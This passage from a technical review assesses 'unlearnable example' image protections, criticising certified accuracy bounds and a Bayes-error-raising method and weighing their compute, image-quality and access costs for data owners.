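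These numbers are much weaker evidence about real trainers than they seem. Wang and colleagues trained ten ResNet-18 networks on the protected images and found that the same parameter typically differed by about 0.01 between runs. Over 11 million parameters, that amounts to a distance of about 33, while the certificate allows the centre to move by only 1. They argue that the random noise covers such differences because it moves each parameter by far more than 0.01. But random noise almost never moves millions of parameters together in directions that improve the model, as training does.

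Wang and colleagues took an ordinary network that had 11.62% accuracy after training on the protected images, and fine-tuned it on a clean fifth of CIFAR-10 while limiting how far its parameters could move. Its accuracy rose to 72.37%, with most of the recovery within a distance of 1. The same fine-tuning raised the certified surrogate's accuracy to only 12.98%, because they had trained the surrogate to tolerate noise in its parameters, which makes its predictions hard to change. The bound therefore covers models close to this unusual surrogate, and ordinary training produces a model outside that region.

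Adversarial training gave 85.03% accuracy on the protected images and 84.97% on clean ones, so the protection had no measurable effect against it. Plain error-minimising noise had almost the same bound, 14.33% in a similar test, and also failed against adversarial training, which reached 85.06%. A low bound evidently doesn't show that a protection will resist adversarial training.

The 72.37% result shows that the certificate is not a general ceiling. The protected images may not have helped the trainer, though, because Fowl and colleagues got a better result with half as many clean images and no protected ones.

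### Raising the error that no classifier can avoid

Zhang, Sun and colleagues tried to remove the dependence on a particular model. If 70% of the photographs that look a certain way show cats and 30% show dogs, the best guess is "cat", and it is wrong 30% of the time. The Bayes error is the average of this unavoidable error over all inputs.

An owner doesn't know the true probabilities, so the method estimates them from similar images. Each of the other images counts toward its own class, weighted by its similarity. Suppose a cat photograph has similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to two other cat photographs and 0.5 to a dog photograph. The estimated probability of "cat" is 1.5/2, or 75%, so the photograph's error is 0.25. If small pixel changes shift the similarities to 0.7, 0.4 and 0.9, the probability falls to 1.1/2, or 55%, and the error rises to 0.45. The method follows the gradient of the average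 error over all the photographs and keeps every pixel within 8/255 of its original value.

Protecting CIFAR-10 with this method raised its estimated Bayes error from 5.65% to 24.53%. ResNet-18 reached 28.12% accuracy after training only on the protected images, and four other architectures reached between 18% and 31%. Many earlier protections lowered accuracy further in the same setting, but when half of the data were clean, this method lowered it much more than they did.

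The theorem states that, with small enough steps, the estimated Bayes error can't end up lower than it started. Even this guarantee requires a smoother objective than the one the method uses. The estimate depends on whichever class is most probable, so its slope jumps where two classes tie. The method is designed to create such ties, and a step taken near one can overshoot.

Two larger gaps remain between the theorem and the protection an owner wants. One is that the estimate may have little to do with the true Bayes error. People can still recognise the protected photographs, so a classifier with a low error exists, and the true Bayes error can't have risen to anything like 24.53%. For photographs, the method measures similarity through the features of a ResNet-18, so the theorem concerns one network's representation of the images.

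The other gap would remain even if the estimate were perfect, because the Bayes error of the protected data limits accuracy only on that data, and the trainer wants accuracy on clean data. Suppose someone randomly mislabels a quarter of a collection of cat and dog photographs. No classifier can predict those labels with less than 25% error. But "cat" is still the most common label for every cat, so a model trained on enough of these photographs could classify clean ones perfectly.

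The case for this method thus rests on its experiments, and one of them uses a baseline that exaggerates the protection's effect. Adversarial training on the protected images gave 74.5% accuracy, which Zhang, Sun and colleagues describe as 21.5% below ordinary training on the originals. But adversarial training on the originals would give only about 85%, so the protection lowers accuracy by about 10 points.

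### What the protection costs the owner

Wang and colleagues needed about 40 hours on one GPU to craft their noise for CIFAR-10, though some other methods craft noise in only seconds. Certifying the result took another hour for CIFAR-10 and 26 hours for the ImageNet subset.

Testing a protection may take longer than crafting it. Three architectures, two kinds of starting weights and five seeds make 30 runs for each dataset. If the auditor also tries five countermeasures on the protected set, that set needs 180 runs, and the other datasets bring the total to 240. At half an hour per run, the whole test takes 120 GPU-hours. An owner can avoid most of these runs by first trying the countermeasures that take the least compute and stopping if one defeats the protection.

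An owner who keeps publishing has to protect each new batch before release, since leaving even a few per cent of the images clean can help a trainer. An owner who accepts the risk from a leaked original can use one noise pattern per class, preparing the patterns in advance and adding them as images arrive.

**Quality for human users.** According to the survey of protective methods by Zhang and colleagues, an unlearnable example should also remain useful to people and authorised users. *DiffUE* (2026) treats this as a trade-off with the strength of the protection. In *APBench*, doubling the budget for error-minimising noise to 16/255 cut the accuracy that a trainer recovered with JPEG compression from 80.72% to 55.96%. UEraser still reached 88.09%, so the owner would publish visibly worse pictures and the protection would still fail.

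A numerical limit on the noise doesn't show whether people will notice it, because the same noise is easier to see on a plain background than on grass. The owner should ask people to do what the images are for, such as judging the colour of a coat, without telling them whether the images are protected. The owner should also test the software that uses the images, because noise designed to fool a trained model may also confuse programs that index a shop's photographs or describe them to blind customers.

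Noise in a published file affects everyone who trains on it, including a university group the owner would like to help. Wang and colleagues suggest giving legitimate users the noise so that they can subtract it. If each class in CIFAR-10 has a single noise pattern, the owner needs to share only ten small images, but anyone who passes them on undoes the protection for the whole collection. Supplying the originals under a licence carries a similar risk.

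Wang and colleagues also point out that a small share of their protected examples in a clean dataset won't hinder authorised training. Researchers would then avoid a damaged model but still lose any benefit from the owner's data. Those who don't know about the noise may waste time or publish wrong conclusions about the data. A public notice would prevent this, but it would also alert every other trainer to the need for a countermeasure.
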